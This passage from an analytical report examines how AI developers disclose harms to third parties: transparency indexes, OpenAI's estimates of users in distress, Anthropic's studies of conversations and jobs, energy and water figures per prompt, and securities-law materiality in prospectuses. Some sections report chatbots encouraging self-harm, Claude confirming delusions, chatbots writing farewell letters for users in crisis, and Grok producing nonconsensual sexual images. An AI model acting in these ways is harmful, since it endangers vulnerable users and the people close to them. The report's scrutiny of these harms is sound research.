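| Google | 15 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.33 | 1.27 | 1.13 | 0.67 |
| Meta | 8 | 1.75 | 1.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 2.75 | 0.00 |
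| OpenAI | 17 | 1.29 | 1.47 | 1.18 | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Anthropic | 9 | 1.33 | 1.22 | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| xAI | 3 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

An average of zero means that none of the developer's reports earned a point. Anthropic's nine release reports contained nothing about the environmental impact of its models or the people who labeled its data, although the company writes some of the industry's most extensive material on catastrophic risk. The averages cover several years, so those for Google and Meta include older reports that may be fuller than their recent ones.

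### The decline in reporting

Environmental reporting fell the most, with an average score of 1.71 in 2022, 0.58 in 2023, 0.65 in 2024 and 0.23 in 2025. Some of this decline may come from a change in who releases models. The sample has 17 models from 2022 but 74 from 2024, and many of the new developers may never have reported on energy.

That can't be the whole explanation, because some developers also began to report less than they used to. Reuel and colleagues give the example of Meta, which reported detailed tests for bias for its OPT model and its first two Llama models but mentioned them only vaguely for its most recent model. They found similar declines at Google and Anthropic.

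The evidence of a lasting decline is weaker for bias than for the environment. The average for bias rose to 1.09 in the third quarter of 2025, its highest since early 2023, while the average for environmental cost fell to 0.18. Only 11 models came out that quarter, so developers may have changed their habits, or a few of the more thorough ones may just have happened to release models then.

Developers disclose some information long after a model's release. OpenAI released GPT-3.5 without any report, and the first results from its own fairness tests of the model appeared a year and a half later. Google and Mistral published environmental figures for Gemini 2.0 and Mistral Large between six and eighteen months after release. Reuel and colleagues consider late results less useful because customers may already have chosen and deployed the model. The delay matters less to people who have been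 harmed, because their questions are usually about the past, such as how much power a company used last year in the area where they live.

### What outside evaluators can and can't supply

The outside evaluations averaged 2.64, against 0.77 for developers' own reports, including those they published after release. The comparison exaggerates the difference. Reuel and colleagues scored each release report on all seven dimensions and gave it a zero for every subject it left out. They searched for outside studies one subject at a time, so a study of bias counted toward bias and was not marked down for omitting energy. A paper about a single subject will nearly always cover it in more detail than a general report does.

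The topics outsiders evaluate are more informative than their scores. Anyone with access to a model can test it for stereotypes or hate speech, and the sample contains 1,388 outside results on sensitive content and 465 on bias. It has 154 on environmental impact and none on labor, because testing a model doesn't reveal who labeled its data or what they earned. Neither Anthropic nor any outside source in the sample had published an evaluation of the environmental impact of Anthropic's models.

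The researchers limited the outside sources to peer-reviewed work and leaderboards, which excludes journalism, court records and workers' testimony. The zero for labor therefore means only that academic evaluators had not filled the gap, and others may still have written about data workers.

### Why developers leave topics out

In September and October 2025, Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people who had experience with evaluations of AI models. Five worked at companies, two at non-profits, two at universities and one at a civil society group. The interviewers showed them charts of the results and asked why reporting had declined, what prevented developers from publishing more and what might change that.

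Several interviewees gave commercial and political reasons for what companies evaluate and report. One who works on model design at an American company said evaluations often go ahead only if they help sell the product, if they affect business metrics or "if regulation forces us". The same person said developers give bias reasonable attention but play it down in the current political climate. An evaluator at a company in Canada said the environment had become "a touchy subject" and that companies report nothing because they don't want to look bad. A third company employee said evaluations help a firm decide how much risk to tolerate, and also named regulation as a motive.

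This fits the relatively high scores for sensitive content. A university researcher said businesses worry that toxic outputs could embarrass them, so toxicity is already part of their risk management. Bias and unequal performance are less likely to damage a company's reputation. The model designer said sensitive content gets intensive testing, especially at OpenAI and Anthropic. If these accounts are right, developers report most on the harms that would also hurt them. Their choice of what to report would then be close to a test of financial materiality, even though no investor asked for the report.

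Other interviewees said that the work is hard. Bias depends on context, and the university researcher said that no tests for it exist. A company evaluator in France said that designing new methods takes a lot of time, and a non-profit employee said there are too few researchers. One person noted that a model's power use depends on the data center's location, and that some computing suppliers won't even disclose a zip code. A startup employee said that sensitive content is easier to define and measure, at least once a tester has settled on a cultural background.

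Reuel and colleagues conclude that environmental reporting declined because developers became less willing to do it, not less able, since they published these figures when they had less money and fewer staff. The argument is strong for developers that own their data centers, but one that rents computing power may depend on a supplier for the numbers. It could still publish the type of chip and the hours of training.

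Reuel and colleagues are more forgiving about labor, which they group with privacy as a subject that lacks reliable methods. This is less convincing, because their appendix lists three sets of standards for judging the conditions of data work, including guidelines from Partnership on AI and the Fairwork principles from the Oxford Internet Institute. A developer can state how many people labeled its data, in which countries and for what pay without new methods. It may not know what a subcontractor pays, but it could say so. The interviewees did not defend the omission. One said that the subject deserves more attention, another called it "of the highest importance", and a third wanted ways for people without technical training to describe their experiences to developers.

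The interviews suggest motives but can't establish why any particular company left something out. The researchers found the interviewees through professional contacts and promised them anonymity. An interviewee who says that "companies" avoid the topic of the environment may be describing their own employer or repeating what people in the industry assume. The researchers also showed interviewees the charts first, which may have led them to explain a decline they would not otherwise have noticed.

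An outsider also can't tell why a report omits a topic. The developer may not have run a test, may have run one and disliked the result, or may have found nothing worth reporting. A developer could remove the doubt by stating that it had not tested for something. Reuel and colleagues had a rule for scoring such statements but never found one.

The interviewees wanted standard templates, automated measuring tools and industry-wide agreement on what to report. A non-profit employee thought better reporting would take legislation. One of the university researchers agreed that governments should be involved but wanted technical experts from outside the companies to advise them, so that the companies would not write their own rules.

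### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

A second count, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), from Stanford and other universities, scores companies instead of individual releases. It checks 13 companies against a list of 100 pieces of information about their leading model as of May 2025, and gives a company one point for each piece it makes public in enough detail. The list covers the resources that went into the model, the model itself, and its use after release. Seven companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, prepared their own answers. For the other six, including Anthropic and xAI, the researchers looked for the information in public documents.

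The average score was about 41 out of 100, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history. Among frontier developers, Anthropic scored 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35, Meta 31 and xAI 14.

One of the 100 points, for labor, requires a company to disclose how it pays the people who create its training data, where they are and what protections they have. IBM earned every point for resources, including this one. xAI earned none of the twelve points for how companies acquire data, which include the labor point. OpenAI earned one of the twelve, Anthropic three and Google four. Earning the labor point may not reveal much about working conditions. In the 2024 edition, much of the new information about labor came from companies that stated they used no human labor to create training data.

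Ten of the 13 companies, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, disclosed none of the main information about the environmental impact of building their models. Meta estimated that training Llama 4 emitted the equivalent of 1,999 tons of carbon dioxide. Only IBM and Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, disclosed how much energy and water they used in training. Google's score of zero here is compatible with the 1.13 it received from Reuel and colleagues, who averaged scores across reports from several years and gave partial credit for technical details.

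Some companies have begun to publish the environmental impact of an average question to their chatbot. Wan and colleagues point out that these figures omit training, and that nobody can calculate a total without knowing how many questions people ask. The list includes the energy use, carbon emissions and water use of the final training run, but a company could get a perfect score without disclosing the facts that matter most to people who live near a data center, such as its location, its noise and what its generators emit.

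Companies earned 25% of the points for data about usage, such as how much people use the model, what they use it for and where they live. No company gave detailed statistics on the amount of use. Anthropic earned 60%, more than most, partly because it had published an analysis of a million conversations. OpenAI earned 20%, and Google and xAI earned nothing. A count of harms is hard to interpret without usage data. A thousand conversations about suicide would be one in every thousand if there were a million conversations in total, but one in every million if there were a billion.

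The average score for impact was 29%, but this score doesn't directly measure what companies disclose about third-party harm. Its seven points are for disclosing products that use the model, numbers of users, and business and government customers, and for publishing an assessment of the model's benefits, with none for an assessment of its harms. Earlier editions included questions about which sectors of the economy the model affected, but the 2025 edition replaced such questions with ones about products and customers. Other parts of the list include points for disclosing security incidents and misuse.

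Anthropic told the researchers that 27 of the 100 items were proprietary. Google justified withholding information by citing trade secrets, the danger that attackers could tamper with its training data, and the lack of a standard method for reporting environmental impact. IBM's score suggests that a company can disclose nearly everything on the list and stay in business, although IBM makes smaller models mainly for business customers and may have less to lose. Trade secrecy is a reasonable ground for withholding a model's design or the computing power used to build it. It is a much weaker ground for withholding what data workers earn, because that information would hardly help a rival copy the model.

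### How much of the fall from 58 to 41 is real

The 17-point fall is the index's best-known result. It gave Stanford HAI's announcement of the 2025 edition its title, *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). In November 2026, *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (2026), a study of what different groups need to know about generative AI, cited the fall as evidence that companies have not improved.

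Most of the fall occurred because the researchers scored a different set of companies. Five of the 14 companies in the 2024 edition were missing in 2025, and four new ones were added, all with low scores: DeepSeek (32), Alibaba (26), Midjourney (14) and xAI (14). The average for the nine companies in both editions fell by about 6 points, from about 55 to 49.

Those 6 points are also hard to interpret because the list changed. Only 9 of the 100 items stayed the same. The researchers wrote 55 new ones and made the other 36 by rewording, splitting or merging old ones. They also set stricter standards. For example, a company could once earn a point by stating that its model generates text, but now it must list the specific abilities it trained the model to have. Wan and colleagues do not say how much the new list lowered the scores, and the 9 unchanged items are too few for a good estimate.

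Companies also cooperated less. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's own summary, reports that 30% of the companies it contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% in 2024. This affects the scores because a company that writes its own report can disclose information that researchers could not have found. Companies that submitted reports scored about twice as high on average as those that did not. Mistral, whose score fell by 37 points, had submitted a report in 2024 but not in 2025, and its leading model was no longer one that anyone could download.

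Some companies did stop publishing information. OpenAI named the supplier of its computing power in 2024 but not in 2025. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed its energy use and carbon emissions for the 2024 edition but not for the 2025 one. Among the companies in both editions, Meta fell by 29 points, OpenAI by 14, Google by 6 and Anthropic by 5, while IBM rose by 31 and Writer by 16. The changed list applied to all of them, so it can't by itself explain why their scores changed so differently. The index is better evidence that frontier developers fell behind the most open companies than that the whole industry became 17 points more secretive.

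### Grades for current harms and the contents of safety frameworks

The *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, has a category called "current harms". A panel of seven experts graded nine companies on evidence up to June 3, 2026. Anthropic got a B−, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a C−, Meta and DeepSeek a D−, and xAI and Mistral an F.

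These grades measure something different from disclosure. Four of the nine indicators behind them are results on standard safety tests. The others cover watermarks, user privacy, protection against people who retrain a model to remove its safeguards, the handling of major incidents, and military use. None is specifically about data workers, energy or jobs. The experts could also weight the indicators as they liked. Anthropic's top grade for current harms is therefore consistent with its getting no points from Reuel and colleagues for labor or the environment.

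The indicators for major incidents and military use are new in this edition. The military-use indicator covers civilians in wars where armed forces use AI, a group the other counts leave out. The Future of Life Institute describes a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children. Asked about Anthropic's possible role in it, chief executive Dario Amodei said he did not know how the military had used the company's system. He maintained that the use had not crossed the company's limits because a human made the final decision. No rule about what a release report must contain would have helped here, because a developer can't report what its customers don't tell it, and the harm may come long after the report.

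Another study, the *AI Model Risk Catalog*, covered far more documents but fewer from frontier developers. Most of its 2,672 model cards came from other makers of AI models. Under 2% of the risks in the cards were socioeconomic or environmental. This suggests that developers across the field commonly neglect these subjects, but it can't show how OpenAI or Google compares with the rest.

Frontier safety frameworks have a narrower purpose than system cards, and they cover even fewer harms to particular groups. Exceptions include Cohere's framework, which lists child sexual exploitation and illegal discrimination. A company may address elsewhere a harm that its framework omits. But the laws in California and New York hold developers accountable for following their frameworks, and that accountability doesn't extend to harms the frameworks leave out.

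### Whether the counts hold for newer models

All of these counts are getting old. The 2025 transparency index covered models including Claude 4, Gemini 2.5, OpenAI's o3 and Grok 3, which their developers have since replaced. It appears to be the latest edition, since researchers were still citing it in November 2026. The latest release reports that Reuel and colleagues scored are from the third quarter of 2025.

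*What Carries Forward?* (2026), a newer count, checks whether developers keep publishing the same information from one version of a model to the next. It applies 24 items from the transparency index to 41 releases from 17 model families, using reports available up to August 29, 2026. It covers only pretraining, the first and largest stage, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text. Data workers do much of their work on chatbots in later stages, when people rate a model's answers and write better ones, so the count can't show whether reporting on their conditions has improved.

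The findings on labor and energy are the most likely to hold. They were consistent across two studies with different methods, and neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires developers to publish anything on either subject. The EU AI Act requires a public summary of training data, which Wan and colleagues expect to raise scores in future editions, but knowing the data's sources would not by itself show what the people who labeled it earned. Under the Act, developers document energy consumption for regulators, not for the public.

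The counts are a poor guide to what developers now publish about users in crisis. Wan and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that OpenAI discloses much more than Anthropic about its models' effects on mental health after release, citing an addendum to the GPT-5 system card about sensitive conversations. OpenAI got no credit for this disclosure in the index, because none of the 100 items covers the subject. Reuel and colleagues would probably count tests of how a model responds to suicidal users as sensitive content, in the same score as hate speech and offensive images.

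None of the counts has a separate category for self-harm, emotional reliance on a chatbot or child safety. A developer could add thorough tests for all three to its system cards, or drop them, without changing its score in the transparency index. These are among the harms behind the growing number of wrongful-death lawsuits against OpenAI and Google, in which families allege that a chatbot encouraged someone's self-harm before their suicide.

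## What companies have measured and published about mental health, jobs and energy

Developers store users' conversations and pay for the electricity, so they can measure some third-party harms, or at least their early signs. OpenAI has estimated how many ChatGPT users show signs of a mental health crisis. Anthropic reports several times a year on the work people give its model, Claude. Google and the French developer Mistral have calculated the carbon emissions and water use of a single answer. None of these figures is a count of people harmed. The companies released nearly all of them in blog posts and research papers, not in system cards or risk reports, and the frontier AI laws don't require them to publish the figures again.

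### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated how many people show signs of serious distress while using ChatGPT. Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* describes this as the first case its writer knew of in which an AI company that size shared such data. The table takes the rates from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) and converts them to numbers of people, using the 800 million weekly users that chief executive Sam Altman had claimed earlier that month.

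| Sign of distress | Share of weekly users | People | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The two suicide figures are defined differently. The share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also covers implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. Windows Central treated the two figures as the same measure.

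Adding the groups together would also overcount, because some users show more than one sign. The total could be anywhere from 1.2 million to about 3 million people. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* said that "millions" of people a week show emotional dependence or plans for self-harm, which is true only if fewer than about 400,000 people are in both groups.

To find these conversations, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what distress looks like and had outside clinicians review its definitions. It did not say how many conversations it examined or how often its detection was wrong. It warned that small differences in method can change the results a great deal because the conversations are so rare. Suppose that 1,500 of every million users really express suicidal intent, and that a detector finds 90% of them but also wrongly flags one in every thousand of the others.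 For every million users, it would flag 1,350 correctly and about 1,000 by mistake. OpenAI acknowledged that it had to accept some false positives, but did not say whether it had corrected its estimates for them.

### Why a rate of concerning chats is not a rate of harm

Many of the 1.2 million people with possible suicidal plans may have been in distress before they opened ChatGPT, and some may have got help because of it. The figure therefore does not measure how many people ChatGPT harmed.

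The rate also leaves out some harms. A chatbot can encourage a delusion that the detector doesn't recognize, and users' families don't appear in the data. Companies also usually can't see what happens after a conversation ends. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who died by suicide after confiding in ChatGPT for months. Her parents learned of the conversations only when a friend looked at her laptop. OpenAI's servers had handled every message, but the messages could not have shown that she died.

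A count of bad replies to people in crisis would come closer to measuring harm, and OpenAI had some of the data for one. It estimated that an update on October 3 had cut the rate of replies about suicide and self-harm that fell short of its standards by 65% in real use, but it did not publish the rate before or after. The rate could, for example, have fallen from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%. With 1.2 million people a week expressing possible suicidal plans, that tenfold difference could affect many people.

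OpenAI's updated model met the company's standards in 91% of more than 1,000 test conversations about self-harm and suicide, up from 77%. OpenAI chose those conversations because they were difficult, so the 9% failure rate is a poor measure of how often the model fails in ordinary use. Clinicians who compared replies on this subject found 52% fewer undesirable ones from the updated model than from the older GPT-4o. Across all the subjects they reviewed, the clinicians agreed with each other only 71–77% of the time on whether a reply was acceptable.

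The same day, OpenAI published a formal safety document, *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). It gives the model's test scores on hard cases but not the estimates of how many users are in distress, which the original system card also lacks. OpenAI promised to include emotional reliance and non-suicidal emergencies in its standard tests of future models, but did not promise to publish the estimates again.

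### Later figures on mental health

The October 2025 rates were still in use the next year. In August 2026, NPR estimated that 1.35 million people were affected by applying the suicide rate to 900 million weekly users, the figure OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) had given in February. By October, OpenAI's *Helping teens learn, plan, and shape the future of AI* put the number of users at 1.2 billion, which at the same rate would mean 1.8 million people. The estimate has thus grown by half since October 2025, though no one has measured the rate again. The real rate may have risen or fallen since OpenAI changed the model.

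OpenAI's newer figures on young people are mostly about time spent using ChatGPT. The Indian Express' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* covers the company's first report on teenage use, from October 2026. Under 2% of teenagers used the chatbot for more than three hours straight, and users took a break or left within five minutes in nearly half of the conversations where a reminder to take one appeared. The average can be low even if a few teenagers, who may be the ones most at risk, use ChatGPT very heavily, and a teenager can describe a suicide plan in well under 15 minutes.

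On the day OpenAI released these figures, Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews technology for families, published tests of the same product. *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, from its Youth AI Safety Institute, reports that testers openly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, and that no parent account received an alert. OpenAI replied that linking accounts can take hours and that much of the testing may have ended before the alerts were active. According to the Indian Express, Common Sense Media answered that some accounts had been linked for long enough, and that alerts came only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. OpenAI could help settle the disagreement by publishing how many alerts it sends and how long they take.

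In the most detailed later study, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic researchers and two outside co-authors analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from December 12 to 19, 2025. They looked for conversations that could lead users to form false beliefs, replace their own moral judgments with Claude's, or let Claude make personal decisions for them. One Claude model removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe".

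About 1 conversation in 1,300 had a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for example because Claude confirmed a delusion about being watched. About 1 in 300 involved a severely vulnerable user, such as someone in an acute crisis. These rates are shares of conversations, so they can't be compared with OpenAI's, which are shares of people over a week.

Unlike OpenAI, Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that harm had occurred. They found evidence in 0.048% of conversations that a user had adopted a false belief, such as the user acting on it. They found signs in 0.018% that a user had done something contrary to their own values, such as sending a message Claude had written and then regretting it. The researchers consider these rates a likely minimum, because people rarely return to a chatbot to report what went wrong. However, rating errors could make the rates too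 high. When the researchers checked Claude's ratings against human ones, more than 95% were within one level of severity. Agreement within one level is a loose standard for the rarest level, because wrongly rating even a small share of "moderate" conversations as "severe" could considerably inflate the "severe" rate.

The study contains evidence of effects on people who never used Claude. Claude's distortions of reality were most often about what someone else thought or felt, such as when it told a user that a partner was clearly a narcissist. The researchers did not try to count the partners and relatives affected. They also removed conversations in which the user showed malicious intent, so the figures don't cover people who use Claude to hurt others.

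Users rated conversations with a moderate or severe potential for harm more favorably than average. This casts doubt on how Anthropic interpreted an earlier study, in which people grew more positive over the course of emotional conversations. Anthropic took this as a sign that Claude does not reinforce negative patterns, but people may also feel better after Claude confirms a delusion.

Sharma and colleagues published the instructions they gave the models that rated the conversations, so another developer could apply the same method to its own chatbot. Outsiders still can't repeat the study on Claude's conversations. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Провал захисту ШІ*, OpenAI and Anthropic gave Transluce, a non-profit research lab, anonymized patterns from users' requests, which it used to simulate more than 50,000 conversations with people in crisis. Transluce found that chatbots now rarely reinforce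 delusions but will often carry out indirect requests, such as writing a farewell letter, sometimes in the same reply as a hotline number. Developers can therefore let outsiders test how chatbots respond without handing over private chats, although these simulations don't measure how many real users make such requests.

### How chats become statistics about jobs

Anthropic has published its Economic Index since February 2025. It uses Claude to read anonymized conversations and match each one to the closest task in O*NET, a US government database that breaks occupations down into thousands of tasks. Anthropic then adds up the matches by occupation. Each match depends on the request rather than the person making it, so a student fixing a bug for homework can add to the total for software developers.

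Later reports added more measures. For the January 2026 edition, Anthropic asked Claude how complex each task was, how much autonomy the user gave it, whether it succeeded, and whether the task was for work, education or personal use. The answers help distinguish students' use from software developers' use, but the success measure relies on Claude's assessment of its own work.

In *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, McCrory and colleagues found that the share of conversations in which users handed over a whole task with little further discussion rose from 27% to 39% over about eight months of 2025. This rise could precede job losses, but it could also mean that the model had improved or that different people had started using it.

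Usage data can't settle which of these is right. Someone who asks Claude to write 50 product descriptions may be a copywriter who wants to finish early, a shop owner who could never have afforded a copywriter, or a manager who has just dismissed one. All three conversations could look the same. The data doesn't include the dismissed copywriter or the graduate the manager would otherwise have hired. It shows even less when a company runs Claude inside its own software, because Anthropic sees the requests but not the company's payroll.

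In June 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that it had lacked information on Claude's effects outside users' sessions and reported the first results of a survey it had launched in April. The survey asks people how they think AI is changing their work and opportunities. A survey is a better way to learn about jobs than reading chats, but if the respondents are Claude users, this one will miss people who lost work to AI and don't use Claude. Respondents may also be wrong about AI's effects on them, since a rejected applicant rarely knows whether a chatbot was the reason.

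*How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), OpenAI's best-known study of this kind, has the same limits and also covers only consumer accounts. It leaves out accounts that businesses buy for their staff, where any effect on employment may be easier to find. Economists inside and outside the company used automated classifiers to sort about a million messages without reading them. The share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% in June 2024 to 73% a year later. In a separate report on business customers, OpenAI said that workers credited ChatGPT Enterprise with saving them 40 to 60 minutes a day. OpenAI presented this as a benefit, and for many workers it probably is. But an employer could also use the saved time to manage with fewer people, and the report does not show how often that happened.

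### Energy and water per prompt

Google's figures for Gemini, published in August 2025, are the best documented of any large developer's. In May 2025, the median text prompt in the Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours of electricity and 0.26 milliliters of water, about five drops, and caused 0.03 grams of carbon dioxide emissions. Google included the AI chips, the computers that support them, idle machines kept ready for surges in demand, and overheads such as cooling. Counting only the active chips, as some earlier estimates did, would have given an energy figure of 0.10 watt-hours.

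Several choices still make the published numbers smaller. Google left out the energy, water and carbon used in training the model. It counted the water that cools its data centers but not the water that power stations use to generate their electricity. It also lowered the carbon figure to account for its purchases of clean energy. At the average carbon intensity of the US grid, 0.24 watt-hours would produce roughly 0.08 grams of carbon dioxide. Google's clean energy contracts elsewhere do not reduce the exhaust that people living near a gas-fired power station breathe.

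A median also doesn't show how much energy the most demanding requests use. If 99 prompts use 0.24 watt-hours each and one long task uses 24 watt-hours, the median is 0.24, but the average is about twice that. Google published neither the average nor the number of prompts, so outsiders can't calculate total energy use. The figure also excludes images and video.

Mistral's analysis from July 2025 is less detailed about daily operation but covers more of the model's life. Mistral estimated that training its Large 2 model and running it for 18 months had emitted 20,400 tons of carbon dioxide and used 281,000 cubic meters of water, enough to fill more than 100 Olympic swimming pools. An answer of about a page accounted for 1.14 grams of carbon dioxide and 45 milliliters of water. The water figure is more than 170 times Google's, but the two aren't directly comparable because the companies counted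 different things and Mistral chose a fairly long answer. A consultancy and the French environment agency helped with the analysis, and two other firms reviewed it.

OpenAI has provided much less. In June 2025 Altman wrote on his personal blog that an average ChatGPT query uses about 0.34 watt-hours and a fifteenth of a teaspoon of water. He did not say what counts as an average query or whether the figures include training.

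To judge how a data center affects their town, residents need totals for each site, which these figures don't include. Google publishes such totals for water in its yearly environmental reports. Its site at Council Bluffs, Iowa, consumed about 980 million gallons in 2023. The reports don't separate AI from services such as search and email, but that matters little to someone worried about the local water supply. Google gives its electricity use only as a company-wide total, so residents can't use the reports to work out the load on their local grid.

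### Schedules, methods and outside checks

A single figure can show that a problem exists. To tell whether it is getting worse, outsiders need the same measurement again.

| Measurement | Repetition | Place of publication | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's estimates of distress | No schedule; OpenAI warned that later figures might not be comparable | Blog post | The definitions in outline |
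| Sharma and colleagues' study of Claude | One week of chats, plus a trend from users' feedback | Research paper | The rating instructions, but not the chats |
| Anthropic Economic Index | Three editions in the first half of 2026, with changes in method | Separate series of reports | Aggregated data, but not the chats |
| Google's figures per prompt | One month, compared with a year earlier | Technical paper and blog post | The formula, but not the meter readings |
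| Mistral's life-cycle analysis | One model | Blog post | The main results, which outside firms reviewed |

The Economic Index comes closest to a regular series, but its method keeps changing. The March 2026 edition used Anthropic's records from one week in February. By June, the company had added a new classifier, was sampling often enough to track usage by the hour, and was reporting results by month. These are improvements, but they make it harder to tell whether a change in the results comes from people working differently or from the new methods.

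A company can improve its method without losing the trend if it also applies the new method to old data. OpenAI did this with its tests in October 2025, when it created new ones for emotional reliance and mental health and also ran them on the August version of the model. Scores rose from 51% in the August version to 98% in the new one for emotional reliance, and from 27% to 93% for mental health. OpenAI could also recalculate its earlier estimates of distress if it still had a sample of the older conversations. Keeping such a sample reduces users' privacy, because these are some of the most personal messages people write.

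Companies also have a commercial reason not to publish. OpenAI's estimates led to headlines about a "staggering mental health crisis", while rivals that had released nothing comparable avoided such coverage. California's SB 243 will at least require every operator of a companion chatbot to report the yearly referral counts.

The case for publishing more is strongest for energy and water, because a company that runs a data center can meter both directly. Figures on mental health and jobs will always need data from elsewhere, such as death records and employment surveys, because a developer can't see whether a user later died or whether a customer dismissed an employee.

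## What investors are told in prospectuses and annual reports

US law requires developers that sell shares to the public to describe the risks that matter to investors, and lets shareholders sue if the account is misleading. Publishing their own measurements, by contrast, is something developers can stop at any time. Two frontier developers went public in 2026. SpaceX, which had acquired xAI in February, listed its shares in June, and Anthropic did so in November. Both described harm that AI might do to people, but mostly as a cause of lawsuits, new regulation and bad publicity for themselves.

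### How US law decides what is material

The US Supreme Court set the basic test of financial materiality in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976). A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important in deciding how to vote. In other words, the fact would significantly change the "total mix" of information available. The Court rejected a looser test, under which a fact was material if a shareholder might find it important, because it feared that companies would protect themselves by burying shareholders in trivial information.

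In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) the Court applied the same test to decisions to buy and sell shares, and explained how to treat events that may never happen. The company must consider both how likely the event is and how large it would be relative to its whole business. A 1% chance of bankruptcy can therefore be material when a $10,000 fine that is sure to be imposed is not.

Neither test measures how badly an event would hurt anyone else. If a chatbot contributes to a death, the death counts only for how it might affect the company, such as through a settlement, a fine, lost customers or a stricter law. Even a harm that affects many people has a magnitude of zero if it has no such consequence for the company.

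Even a material fact does not always have to come out. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Court held that pure silence does not violate the SEC's main anti-fraud rule. A company breaks that rule only if the omission makes something it did say misleading. The duty to speak comes from more specific rules about what each document must contain, and several of them affect third-party harm:

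- Under the rule on risk factors, a company must discuss the material factors that make its shares a speculative or risky investment.
- Under the rule on legal proceedings, it can leave out an ordinary claim for damages worth no more than 10% of its current assets, though it must add similar claims together.
- Under accounting rules, it must set money aside for a loss that is probable and that it can reasonably estimate. If a loss is only reasonably possible, it must disclose the loss but doesn't have to set money aside.

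The 10% rule allows a rich company to omit very large claims from its list of legal proceedings. Anthropic had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, according to AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz. It could therefore have left out an ordinary claim for $13 billion, although a claim that size would probably have to appear elsewhere in the prospectus.

Pollution cases have a much lower threshold, but only once a government authority is a party. The company must then disclose the case unless it reasonably expects to pay less than $300,000, or less than a higher limit of its choosing, up to $1 million. It might therefore have to disclose a regulator's case over a data center's exhaust but not a family's lawsuit for the same amount.

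The law is strictest for a prospectus. People who buy shares in the offering can sue the company for leaving out a required material fact, without having to prove that it meant to deceive them.

### A large harm that comes out immaterial

Suppose people use a chatbot to make fake sexual images of 10,000 women, causing each woman harm valued at $50,000, or $500 million in total. The company's lawyers put the chance of liability at 10%, because users typed the requests and many of the women will never learn which tool made the images. If the company is liable, the lawyers expect it to settle for $100 million. Its expected cost is therefore $10 million, or 2% of the harm.

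The table compares these sums with the annual revenue of SpaceX, Anthropic and an invented maker of a small image app. Fortune (2026) reported SpaceX's revenue for 2025. The Anthropic figure is Mowshowitz's and covers the twelve months to September 2026.

| Company | Annual revenue | Expected cost ($10 million) | Settlement ($100 million) | Whole harm ($500 million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small app maker | $50 million | 20% | 200% | 1,000% |
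| SpaceX | $18.7 billion | 0.05% | 0.5% | 2.7% |
| Anthropic | $35 billion | 0.03% | 0.3% | 1.4% |

Auditors often start with a rule of thumb that an item below 5%, usually of profit, is probably immaterial. Under this rule, a larger company can do more harm before any of it is material. Anthropic would stay below 5% of revenue, the measure used here, even if it paid every woman in full, while the app maker would have to warn its investors because the settlement would bankrupt it.

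SEC staff warned in 1999 against judging importance by percentages alone. A small case can matter to investors if it reveals a wider problem or threatens an important part of the business. In the example, a ban on the chatbot in one country might cost the company far more than the settlement. That possibility helps explain why SpaceX told investors about Grok, xAI's chatbot, in some detail.

### SpaceX on sexual images, gas turbines and water

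SpaceX's prospectus changed several times before the company sold its shares to the public. The Star's *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026) quoted a version from April, before SpaceX made the document public on May 20. SpaceX filed amendments on June 1 and June 3. It listed its shares on June 12 and raised $75 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026).

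In the risk factors of its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), SpaceX disclosed that regulators and law enforcement authorities in the United States and abroad were investigating allegations that people had used its AI products to create "nonconsensual explicit images or content representing children in sexualized contexts". It also disclosed class action lawsuits over such allegations, and an inquiry that the Irish data protection authority opened in February 2026 into Grok's use of Europeans' personal data, including children's. SpaceX warned that these matters could lead to further lawsuits, penalties and bad publicity, any of which would harm its business.

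These sentences describe harm to SpaceX. The company acknowledged that people had made allegations, but did not state whether Grok had produced the images, how many it had produced or how many children they depicted. In the same prospectus, SpaceX did give a figure for its business, stating that 117 million people a month use Grok's AI features, according to WIRED's *SpaceX Listed Grok's 'Spicy' Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing*.

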